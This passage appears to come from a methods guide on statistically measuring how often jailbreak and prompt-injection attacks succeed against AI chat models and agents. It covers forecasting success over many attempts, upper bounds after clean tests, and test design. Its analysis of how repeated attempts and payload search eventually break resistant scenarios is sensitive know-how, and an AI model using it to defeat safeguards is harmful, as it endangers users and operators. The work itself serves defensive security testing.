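Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. The average is then 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, and the constant in front of N^(−α) is 10.14/6, or about 1.69.

| Attempts | If every scenario had a 9.1% chance | Beta-binomial, exact | Beta-binomial, large-N law |
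|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% | 32.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

At ten attempts the law's estimate is eight percentage points too low, so a tester should use the exact formula there. Feng and colleagues also give a correction for small N, which replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2 and brings the result back to 40.7%.

The curve flattens because each failure is evidence that the scenario is resistant. After j failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt works is α/(α + β + j). This chance starts at 9.1% and falls to 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after a hundred. It falls because attacks have already succeeded in the weak scenarios, leaving the resistant ones, and not because any scenario has changed.

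Under the power law with α = 0.4, each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken scenarios by about 0.4 (10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.398). Halving that share therefore takes about 5.7 times as many attempts, whereas about seven more attempts would halve it if every scenario had the same 9.1% chance of being broken on each attempt.

The all-success rate depends on the scenarios where the attack nearly always works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) adapts the model to that rate. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, three attempts all succeed in 0.88% of scenarios, about twelve times the 0.075% given by cubing the average success rate.

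### Why the most resistant scenarios matter so much

The slow decline doesn't depend on the beta distribution in particular. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a puzzle from two earlier experiments, one on mathematics problems and one on jailbreaks. For each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the chance of getting no heads does with repeated flips of a biased coin. But the average failure rate across all items followed a power law, falling in proportion to k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and b is a constant.

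Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows such a law if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The rest of the distribution affects the constant but not the exponent. For the beta distribution, b is α.

After k attempts, most scenarios with a success probability well above 1/k have been broken, and most with a probability well below 1/k have not. The share of scenarios still unbroken is therefore roughly the share with a success probability below 1/k. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, about 30% of scenarios have a success probability below 1%, and 26% remain unbroken after 100 attempts. About 12% have a success probability below 0.1%, and 11% remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts.

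One model in the jailbreak data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Its success rate rose faster because attacks succeeded on every request within the allowed attempts, so no group of highly resistant requests remained to slow the average. A tester therefore cannot assume a power law for a new agent without checking how the scenarios differ in difficulty.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

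Feng and colleagues turned the beta-binomial model into a forecasting method called SABER. The tester makes n attempts on each item, finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, and extends the curve to a larger number N. The version that did best in most of their tests starts from the any-success rate already measured at n:

predicted any-success at N = 1 − (1 − any-success at n) × (n/N)^α

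If 73.6% of scenarios break within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 is 1 − 0.264 × 0.398, or 89.5%.

To test SABER, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, for twelve combinations of attack, chat model and judge. They then used it to predict the any-success rate at 1,000 attempts from a random 100 attempts per request. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method, the plug-in calculation applied to each request separately.

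The simpler method allows for differences between requests, but it treats any request with no observed successes as having a true success rate of zero. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts. The method would then predict that the request never succeeds, although it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Testers who use each request's observed rate therefore underestimate success over many attempts, and those who average the rates first overestimate it.

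The paper is inconsistent about the size of the improvement. The abstract gives SABER's error as 1.66 points, and the introduction gives 1.25. The twelve errors in the main table average 1.66, and no table supports 1.25. For the same forecast, the discussion of a chart gives 1.8 points for SABER and 9.4 for the simpler method. By either pair of figures, SABER's error is less than a fifth of the simpler method's.

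Some errors were also larger than the average. In one combination, SABER predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Its predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous in a security test than overestimating because it makes the model look safer than it is.

The fitted parameters also explain why the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini reversed by 15 attempts. With one of the judges, the attack that did better at first had α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, which gives an average success rate of 27% per attempt. The other had α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, which gives 15%. The first attack worked very often on some requests and hardly ever on many others, while the second had fewer requests with success rates close to zero. The fitted curves put the chance of at least one success in 15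 attempts at about 52% for the first attack and 56% for the second. At 1,000 attempts, the measured rates were 75% and 93%.

These results are encouraging for chat models, but they don't show that the method works for agents. An agent's success probability can depend on its tools, its files and whether it ever reaches the payload, any of which could produce a group of scenarios in which attacks never succeed. Feng and colleagues had 159 requests, while many agent tests have a few dozen scenarios. With only 40 requests, their average error rose to 2.9 points. At 1,000 attempts, the true rates in their main test were all between 72% and 100%, so it included no case in which most requests still failed.

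### Very rare or impossible

The figures for Opus 4.5 provide a simple test of the beta-binomial model on attacks against agents. Choosing α and β to match the rates for one and ten attempts gives α of about 1.15 and β of about 23. The model then predicts 85% at a hundred attempts, 22 points above the measured 63%. The same calculation predicts 95% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with a measured 92%, and 93% for GPT-5.1, compared with a measured 88%. SABER would have used the results for each scenario and might have predicted these rates better, but readers of published results often have only two points on an average curve.

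A cruder model fits the Opus 4.5 results much better. If 37% of cases are immune and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%, the predicted rates are 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%, almost exactly the measured ones. If this model is right, the success rate has already reached its limit, and further attempts with the same attacks would not raise it.

But the same three figures fit equally well if the 37% are not immune and each attempt on them has a 0.01% chance.

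| Attempts | 37% of cases immune | 37% of cases with a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 63.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.0% | 66.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 86.4% |

No analysis of the first 100 attempts can reliably show which of these columns is right. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios and 37 of them withstand 100 attempts each, so 3,700 attempts fail. If each of those attempts had a 0.01% chance of success, the probability of seeing no success would be 0.9999³⁷⁰⁰, or 69%. If the scenarios were immune, it would be 100%. The result only slightly favours immunity, yet at 10,000 attempts per scenario the two explanations imply a difference of 23 percentage points in the share of scenarios with at least one success.

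Statistical models settle the matter by assumption. An ordinary beta distribution gives no weight to a probability of exactly zero, so every scenario breaks eventually and the any-success rate always approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of requests can never succeed:

any-success at N ≈ (1 − π) × [1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)]

The rate now levels off at 1 − π. However, π is hard to estimate, because increasing it slightly has nearly the same effect on the data as having more scenarios with rates just above zero. In three of the twelve combinations, the plain beta distribution did not clearly pass Feng and colleagues' test of fit. They suggest this is because too many requests had observed rates near 0% or 100%.

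Because n attempts cannot resolve probabilities between 0 and 1/n, Schaeffer and colleagues count how many items fall in that range and choose a distribution that puts the same share there, without assigning each item a rate of zero. On simulated data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error roughly tenfold compared with fitting a straight line to the success curve on logarithmic axes. The method still relies on the chosen distribution to determine how probabilities are spread within that range, and so to distinguish items where success is rare from those where it is impossible.

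Better evidence may come from how the system works. If the mail software blocks all email to outside addresses, the tester has reason to treat that attack as impossible, as long as the block has no flaw. If the agent can send the email but has declined every time, it is safer to assume a small positive probability of success. Either way, the conclusion applies only to the attacks in the test. When CAISI wrote new attacks for the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%.

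A tester who has to extrapolate can calculate the rate under both assumptions and report the range. In the Opus 4.5 example, the range would be 63% to 66.5% at 1,000 attempts, which is narrow enough to be useful, but it would widen to 63% to 86% at 10,000. The upper limits assume that the small probability is 0.01%. At 0.1%, the upper limit for 1,000 attempts would be 86%, although that model fits the measured rate at 100 attempts less well.

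### Forecasting from the most successful payloads

The success rate of the best payload, like the any-success rate, grows with the number of payloads tried. An attacker who tries many payloads on a private copy of the agent wants to know how high that rate will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from the upper end of the distribution of success rates and ignores the many payloads that hardly ever work.

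They call the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. To forecast the highest elicitation probability among a large number of queries, they measure it for a smaller sample and convert each value p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that under fairly general conditions the upper ends of many distributions take one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls almost in a straight line as ψ increases, once ψ is high. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to higher scores.

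A simplified example with two points shows how the forecast grows. Suppose the best 1 in 100 payloads has a success probability of at least 0.1%, and the best 1 in 1,000 has at least 1%. The values of −log p, using natural logarithms, are 6.91 and 4.61, so a tenfold increase in payloads reduced −log p by a third. If the pattern continues, −log p falls to 3.07 and then 2.05, so the best 1 in 10,000 would have a success probability of 4.6%, and the best 1 in 100,000 would have 12.9%. An attacker with enough payloads could expect to find a fairly reliable one, even though a test of 1,000 found little above 1%.

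Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a competing method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

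A tenfold difference in success rate can matter a great deal to an attacker. Going from 3% to 30%, for example, turns a payload from a nuisance into a dependable tool. These forecasts are therefore better for deciding whether to run a larger test than for certifying an agent.

The method also relies on conditions that an attack on an agent may not meet. Future queries must come from the same distribution as the sample, and Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt, though they note that real ones may. Most of their measurements used the model's own probability for a specific piece of text, which took one calculation per query. An agent's harmful action comes at the end of a whole rollout, so a tester would normally have to run each payload many times and count the successes. A smaller experiment did count sampled answers, using 100 to 500 per query, and its average error on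 the logarithmic scale was only 0.17, but those were also chat answers. Their tests of harmful actions used multiple-choice questions and did not require the model to act.

Running 1,000 payloads 100 times each would take 100,000 rollouts. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by stopping early on payloads whose scores are unlikely to be among the highest. But the ten highest scores must come from payloads that succeeded at least once, since the score for an observed rate of zero is minus infinity. Against a highly resistant agent, fewer than ten of the 1,000 payloads might ever succeed, in which case the tester would have too few points to fit the line.

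## How many trials a claim of resistance needs

A test in which every attack fails gives no success rates to extrapolate from, but it still limits how high the true rate can be. Ten failed attacks in a row can't rule out a rate of 20%, as the earlier coin-toss table showed. They do make a rate of 50% hard to believe, because an agent with that rate would pass only about one such test in a thousand. The upper confidence bound is the rate above which a test with no successes would be too unlikely to accept, which usually means a probability below 5%.

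If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all ten attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 25.9%. For n failed attempts, the bound p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Rounding up to 3 gives the rule of three, which puts the bound at about 3/n.

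The rule comes from medicine, where *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) described it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. The rule's estimate is slightly too high, which is the safer direction. For 20 attempts with no successful attack, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%. Above 30 attempts, the error is less than half a percentage point. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) also uses this threshold.

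| Clean attempts | One-sided 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% | 13.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The last column is higher because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end. Its upper end after a clean test is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. But a success rate can't be below zero, so no error is possible at the lower end. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the interval then gives 97.5% confidence. Either convention is fine if the tester says which one they used. Otherwise, a reader who sees "up to 1.2%" from one laboratory and "up to 1%" from another may think the agents differ when both resisted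 all 300 attempts.

A 95% upper bound of 1% means that an agent with a true rate of 1% or more would show so few successful attacks at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%. If 20 companies each test an agent whose true rate is exactly 1%, with 299 attempts each, on average one of them will see no successes. A reader who sees only that company's result will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

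### From the claim to the number of attempts

A tester planning a test needs the calculation in the other direction. To claim that the rate is below q after a clean test, the number of attempts must be at least:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

Claiming with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time requires 59 attempts with no successes. A claim of "under 1%" requires 299, and "under 0.1%" requires 2,995. With a two-sided 95% confidence interval, the numbers are 72, 368 and 3,688.

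One success in 300 attempts is enough to defeat the claim of "under 1%", even though the observed rate is only 0.33%. The bound is now the value of p at which the chance of no more than one success is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For n = 300, this gives 1.57%, compared with 0.99% when no attack succeeds. The tester can still make the claim from a larger test, and the table shows the required size.

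| Claim | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Allowing for one or two successful attacks is often worthwhile. An agent with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit in a claim of "under 1%", still has a 26% chance of at least one success in 299 attempts, and so of failing a test that allows none. The chance of failing falls to 8% if the plan allows one success in 473 attempts, and to 3% if it allows two in 628.

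The tester has to choose the row and column before starting. Suppose the plan was 299 attempts with no successes allowed, but one attack succeeds, and the tester then adds 174 attempts to try to pass with one success in 473. An agent with a true attack success rate of exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5.0% to 7.6%.

All of these numbers assume independent attempts, and a tester who repeats a few scenarios many times generally needs more.

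### An attacker with many tries

A rate below 1% per attempt offers little protection against someone who can try a hundred times. To claim that an attacker with k tries succeeds with a probability below q, the tester has to show that 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is below q. That requires k times as many clean attempts:

n = k · ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

To show that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, a test needs 5,841 attempts with no successes. The success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.051%, or one in 1,950. Showing that the chance is less than 1% takes 29,808 attempts with no successes.

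A modest test does little to support a claim that an agent resists repeated attempts. If 100 attempts all fail, the same formula gives an upper bound of 95% on an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in another 100. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the bound is still 26%. This equals the bound on a single attempt after ten failures, because 1,000 attempts contain only ten blocks of 100.

If each test attempt uses a scenario drawn at random, this bound applies to the average attack success rate across scenarios, even when some are more vulnerable than others. The rate in a weak scenario can be far higher. If the attacker revises the payload after each response, the tester has to count whole campaigns instead of single attempts, and needs 59 campaigns of 100 revisions each with no successful attack.

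### Why the usual ± interval fails at zero

Most published error bars use the formula p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate and n is the number of attempts. With no successes, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% whatever n is. The medical paper *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that such approximate methods do not work when no adverse events occur, and that studies often omit the interval in that case.

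The formula is also inaccurate when the success rate is near zero. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. A bell curve is symmetric, whereas a count of rare successes is lopsided because it can't fall below zero. Suppose an agent's true rate is 1% and many testers make 100 attempts each. 37% of them will see no successes and calculate an interval of zero width, which misses the true rate. The supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

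*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked the usual 95% interval on 80,000 simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. The simulated true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so relatively few were as low as the rates in tests of robust agents, where the interval is less reliable. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did badly. If all 100 attacks in a test fail, every resample also contains 100 failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

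Three alternatives give sensible answers at zero. The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate. A value p stays in the interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of its standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

With p̂ = 0, this simplifies to p ≤ z²/(n + z²), or about 3.84/(n + 3.84). The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities, as the bounds above do. A Bayesian interval uses the test results to update a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, s successes in n attempts give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s.

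*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) reports that two standard attack templates had no successes against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 144 cases from AgentDojo's banking tasks, with a Wilson interval of 0% to 2.60%. The other interval methods would give the following results for 0 in 144.

| Method | One-sided 95% upper bound | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ± formula | 0% | 0% to 0% |
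| Wilson | 1.84% | 0% to 2.60% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.06% | 0% to 2.53% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.04% | 0.02% to 2.51% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 1.32% | 0.0003% to 1.73% |

The Jeffreys prior is a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5, which puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1. The Bayesian intervals start slightly above zero only because the method cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end, so their lower ends are not evidence that an attack can succeed.

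Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide in practice. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples. Both judged the methods by how often the intervals contain the true rate and by how wide they are. A tester who claims resistance mainly needs to avoid setting the upper limit too low. An agent with a true attack success rate of 1.84%, the one-sided Wilson bound, would resist all 144 attempts 6.9% of the time, and an agent at the Jeffreys bound of 1.32% would do so about 15% of the time. Clopper–Pearson limits this chance to 5%, so it is the better choice for an upper bound after a test with no successful attacks. Its two-sided limit is also slightly lower than Wilson's here, so the usual objection that it is too wide doesn't apply.

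Sample size matters more than the choice between these methods, and here the sample size is uncertain. Other rates in the same column of *Learning to Inject*, such as 1.16% and 3.37%, cannot come from 144 cases, but they match 11 and 32 successes in 949, the size of the full benchmark. If the zeros also came from 949 cases, the upper end of the Wilson interval would be 0.40% instead of 2.60%.

The usual formula produces impossible values when there are only a few successes. The same paper reports one success in 32 attempts for a template attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections. The usual formula would give an interval of −2.9% to 9.2%, while the paper's Wilson interval is 0.55% to 15.74%. Five other templates had no successes in 32 attempts each, but their Wilson intervals still extend up to 10.72%.

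### How much the prior can decide

When no attacks succeed in a test, the choice of prior affects a Bayesian result more than usual. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a dye for medical scans. The old dye caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. A uniform prior gives almost the same bound, about 3/(n + 1). But other priors that statisticians regard as neutral give bounds between nearly zero and 1.8%.

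Winkler and colleagues therefore prefer a prior based on actual knowledge. Their prior has the old dye's risk as its average and gives a 95% chance that the new dye's risk is less than five times the old dye's. After the 167 patients, the upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

Most of that improvement comes from assuming that the two dyes are similar, not from the new patients' results. If the new dye were as risky as the old one, there would still be about a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction, so the absence of reactions is very weak evidence that the new dye is safer. An agent's developer could likewise assume that a new version of a model is similar to the old one, and for an internal decision that may be the best use of what the developer knows. To persuade an outsider, the developer should also give the bound without this assumption,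 since a security test is meant partly to check whether the versions are similar.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that a high bound isn't always the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. *The First Positive* reports that this figure gave her a 1.7% chance of having the disorder. The average of the researchers' own estimate for the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, gave 5.3%, so the "conservative" bound had made the disorder look about a third as likely.

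The same mistake is possible with graders. Suppose a grader raises no false alarms in 300 runs without a payload and then flags 60 of 10,000 attacks as successful. Its false-alarm rate could be as high as 1%, which would produce about 100 false alarms in 10,000 attempts. A tester who corrected the results using that upper bound could dismiss all 60 flagged attacks as false alarms, making the agent look safer by assuming a less accurate grader.

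### Comparing two agents

Showing that one agent is more resistant than another takes far more attempts than showing that either has a low rate. For agents with success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of attempts on each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the risk of reporting a difference between equally vulnerable agents at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (its power). Telling a 1% attack success rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 attempts on each agent. With 300 attempts on each, the test would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting this twofold difference.

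Larger differences need fewer attempts. Telling a 1% success rate from 5% takes about 280 attempts per agent, and telling 10% from 20% takes about 200. When both rates are low and the ratio between them is fixed, the number of attempts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the rates, so telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 per agent.

A drop to zero can be weaker evidence than it looks. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that its defence reduced the rate of completed attacks on a web-navigation benchmark from 2.4% to 0%. The benchmark's reported rates all fit a test of 84 cases, which would mean a fall from two successes to none. If the defence had no effect and the true rate were still 2.4%, 84 attempts would produce no successes 13% of the time. The one-sided upper bound for the defended model is 3.5%, higher than the rate measured without the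 defence. Much better evidence in the same table is that the share of cases in which the attack at least began to redirect the agent fell from 20.2% to 1.2%, or from 17 cases to one.

Testers shouldn't compare one agent's upper bound with another agent's observed rate. If Agent A has no successful attacks in 300 attempts, its upper bound is 1%. If Agent B has one in 300, its observed rate is 0.33%. Comparing these figures makes A look three times worse, although it had the better result. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for inviting this comparison. It also points out that pessimism builds up when testers combine several bounds. Suppose an agent resists all 300 attempts on each of ten attack goals. Adding the ten 1% bounds suggests that an attacker who tries each goal once could succeed up to 10% of the time. But if the ten rates added up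 to 10%, at least one of the 3,000 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The combined result limits the sum of the rates to about 1%.

For small counts, a tester can compare agents with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur if the agents were equally vulnerable. Bowyer and colleagues find this test too cautious and prefer a Bayesian comparison, which draws many possible attack success rates for each agent from its beta distribution and counts how often one agent's rate exceeds the other's. Suppose attacks succeed 0 times in 300 on Agent A and 5 times in 300 on Agent B. Fisher's two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. With uniform priors, the Bayesian method gives a 98.5% probability that B is more vulnerable. Because the same data can support different conclusions under the two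 methods, a tester who picks the method after seeing the results can choose whether to announce a difference.

### Testing both agents on the same cases

Pairing can reduce the number of attempts needed to compare two agents. The tester gives both agents the same scenario and payload, and records each pair of outcomes. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the attack succeeds on exactly one agent, because the other pairs don't help to rank them. If the agents are equally vulnerable, each of these pairs is equally likely to favour either one. Six such pairs that all favour the same agent give a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.03, while five give about 0.06.

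The saving depends on how much the successful attacks overlap. The approximate numbers below are for agents with attack success rates of 1% and 2%, with the same 80% power.

| Attacks that work on the safer agent | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| All of them also work on the other agent | 800 |
| Half of them also work on the other agent | 1,600 |
| They work on the other agent only as often as chance predicts | 2,300 |

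Each pair consists of one attempt on each agent, so the saving is about two thirds at best and nothing at worst.

*Learning to Inject* shows the benefit of pairing in a comparison of two attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over 144 tasks, the published intervals correspond to 18 successes for a trained attack and 11 for a random search. Treating the counts as two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.17, which is weak evidence of a difference. The paper's McNemar test, which pairs results by task, gives 0.016. The exact version of the test gives that value if the trained attack succeeded on all 11 tasks where the random search did, and on 7 more.

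Pairing works well for saved payloads but is harder with an attacker who adapts to each agent, because the payloads soon differ. The tester can still pair the scenarios, although the outcomes may then be less correlated. With small samples, the usual ± interval for a paired difference is unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues found that only Bayesian methods came close to the stated confidence level in their paired simulations.

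### Stopping a test early

Fixing the number of attempts in advance can waste effort on an obviously weak agent. Sequential tests let the tester check the results after every attempt and stop once they are clear enough, and the tests' error rates account for the repeated checking. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

The tester chooses two success rates to distinguish, such as 1% and 5%, and after each trial updates the ratio of the results' probability at 5% to their probability at 1%. The ratio starts at 1. A failed attack is slightly more likely at 1%, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. A success is five times as likely at 5%, so it multiplies the ratio by 5. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the tester stops and accepts 5% when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and accepts 1% when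 it falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

With no successes, the ratio falls below the lower limit of 0.053 after 72 failures (0.9596⁷² ≈ 0.051). Each success adds about 39 to the number of failures needed. Two successes in the first two attempts end the test, because 5 × 5 is above the upper limit of 19. The test takes about 110 attempts on average if the true rate is 1%, and fewer if it is 5%. A fixed test with the same error rates would need 181 attempts, and four or fewer successes would favour 1%.

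The true rate may still be above 1% when the test favours 1%. The test controls the risk of mistaking a 5% agent for a 1% agent and the reverse, but not the risk of error at rates in between. After 72 straight failed attacks, the exact upper bound on the true rate is still 4.1%. If the true rate were 2%, twice the claimed rate, the test would still end in favour of 1% about seven times in ten.

To support a claim of "under 1%", the tester has to make 1% the higher of the two rates. A test that distinguishes 0.1% from 1% with the same error rates stops after 326 straight failures, and each success adds about 254 attempts. If no attack succeeds, this takes slightly more attempts than the fixed test's 299, but the tester can continue after a success without departing from the plan.

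Stopping at the first success without a sequential method exaggerates the rate, and the exaggeration is worse for robust agents. If the tester reports one success divided by the number of attempts, the average reported rate is:

−p · ln(p) / (1 − p)

This average is twice the true rate when the true rate is 20%, as in the earlier example. When the true rate is 1%, the average is 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate. A tester who wants to stop after r successes can choose r in advance, with r at least 2, and report (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of attempts it took. This estimate is correct on average. If r is 5 and the fifth success comes at attempt 401, the estimated rate is 4/400, or 1%.

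The opposite bias arises when a developer patches the agent after each successful attack and restarts the count. Restarting is reasonable, since the patched agent may have a different rate. But if the patches have no effect and the true rate stays at 1%, each new round has a 5% chance of reaching 299 attempts without a success. After 14 rounds, the agent is more likely than not to have passed at least once. The developer therefore has to report the failed rounds along with the successful one, or confirm the final version with a fresh test whose size was fixed in advance.

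## Dividing the trials between scenarios, payloads and repeats

A tester who can run 1,000 rollouts could run one scenario 1,000 times or 1,000 scenarios once each. Suppose no attack succeeds either way. After 1,000 repeats of the mailbox attack, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.3% for that email in that mailbox, but the tester has learned nothing about calendar invitations or web pages. After one run of each of 1,000 scenarios, the 0.3% bound applies to the average rate across scenarios of that kind. But the mailbox attack has been tried only once, and a single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95% in that scenario.

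Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In a security test with 100 scenarios, more repeats can establish how well an agent resists those scenarios, but establishing how well it resists others like them requires more scenarios.

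The wider claim also requires that the scenarios resemble a random sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the population behind a test as hypothetical and unseen. Testers usually write their scenarios by hand, so they may leave out some kinds of attack, and no formula can correct for that omission.

Some papers report two kinds of standard error. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) gives its main score a "rerun" standard error, which covers only the randomness of repeating the same tasks. The standard error for its pass rates treats each task as one unit. A reader who misses this difference could wrongly conclude that the main score is more precise because its standard error covers fewer sources of variation.

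### Splitting the variance

Suppose a test runs each of n scenarios m times, and each scenario has its own success probability p. Let μ be the mean of p across scenarios and B the variance of p between scenarios. For a yes/no outcome, repeats of one scenario have variance p(1 − p). The average of this over all scenarios is W, the variance within scenarios, and B + W = μ(1 − μ).

The average of m repeats in a randomly chosen scenario has a variance of B + W/m, because repeating a scenario averages out only the randomness within it. Averaging over n independent scenarios divides this by n:

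Var = B/n + W/(nm)

Extra repeats of each scenario shrink only the second term, which comes from variation within scenarios. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time in a quarter of scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is 20%, the variance between scenarios (B) is 0.12, and the average variance within a scenario (W) is 0.04. The precision of an estimate from 1,000 rollouts can then vary greatly depending on how they are divided between scenarios and repeats.

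| Scenarios | Repeats of each | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 11.0 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 34.6 points |

If the tester wants the rate for only the 100 scenarios in the second row, the term B/n drops out and the standard error is 0.6 points.

The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance that lies between scenarios:

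ρ = B / (B + W)

In the example it is 0.75. It would be 0 if every scenario had the same success probability, and 1 if the attack always worked in some scenarios and never in the others. It is also the correlation between two repeats of the same scenario. Substituting ρμ(1 − μ) for B and (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ) for W turns the variance into:

Var = μ(1 − μ)/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the variance of nm independent attempts. The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which repeating scenarios inflates that variance. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would give the same precision. With 100 scenarios, ten repeats and a ρ of 0.75, the design effect is 7.75, so the effective sample size of the 1,000 attempts is about 129. It cannot exceed n/ρ, which is about 133 here, however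 large m becomes.

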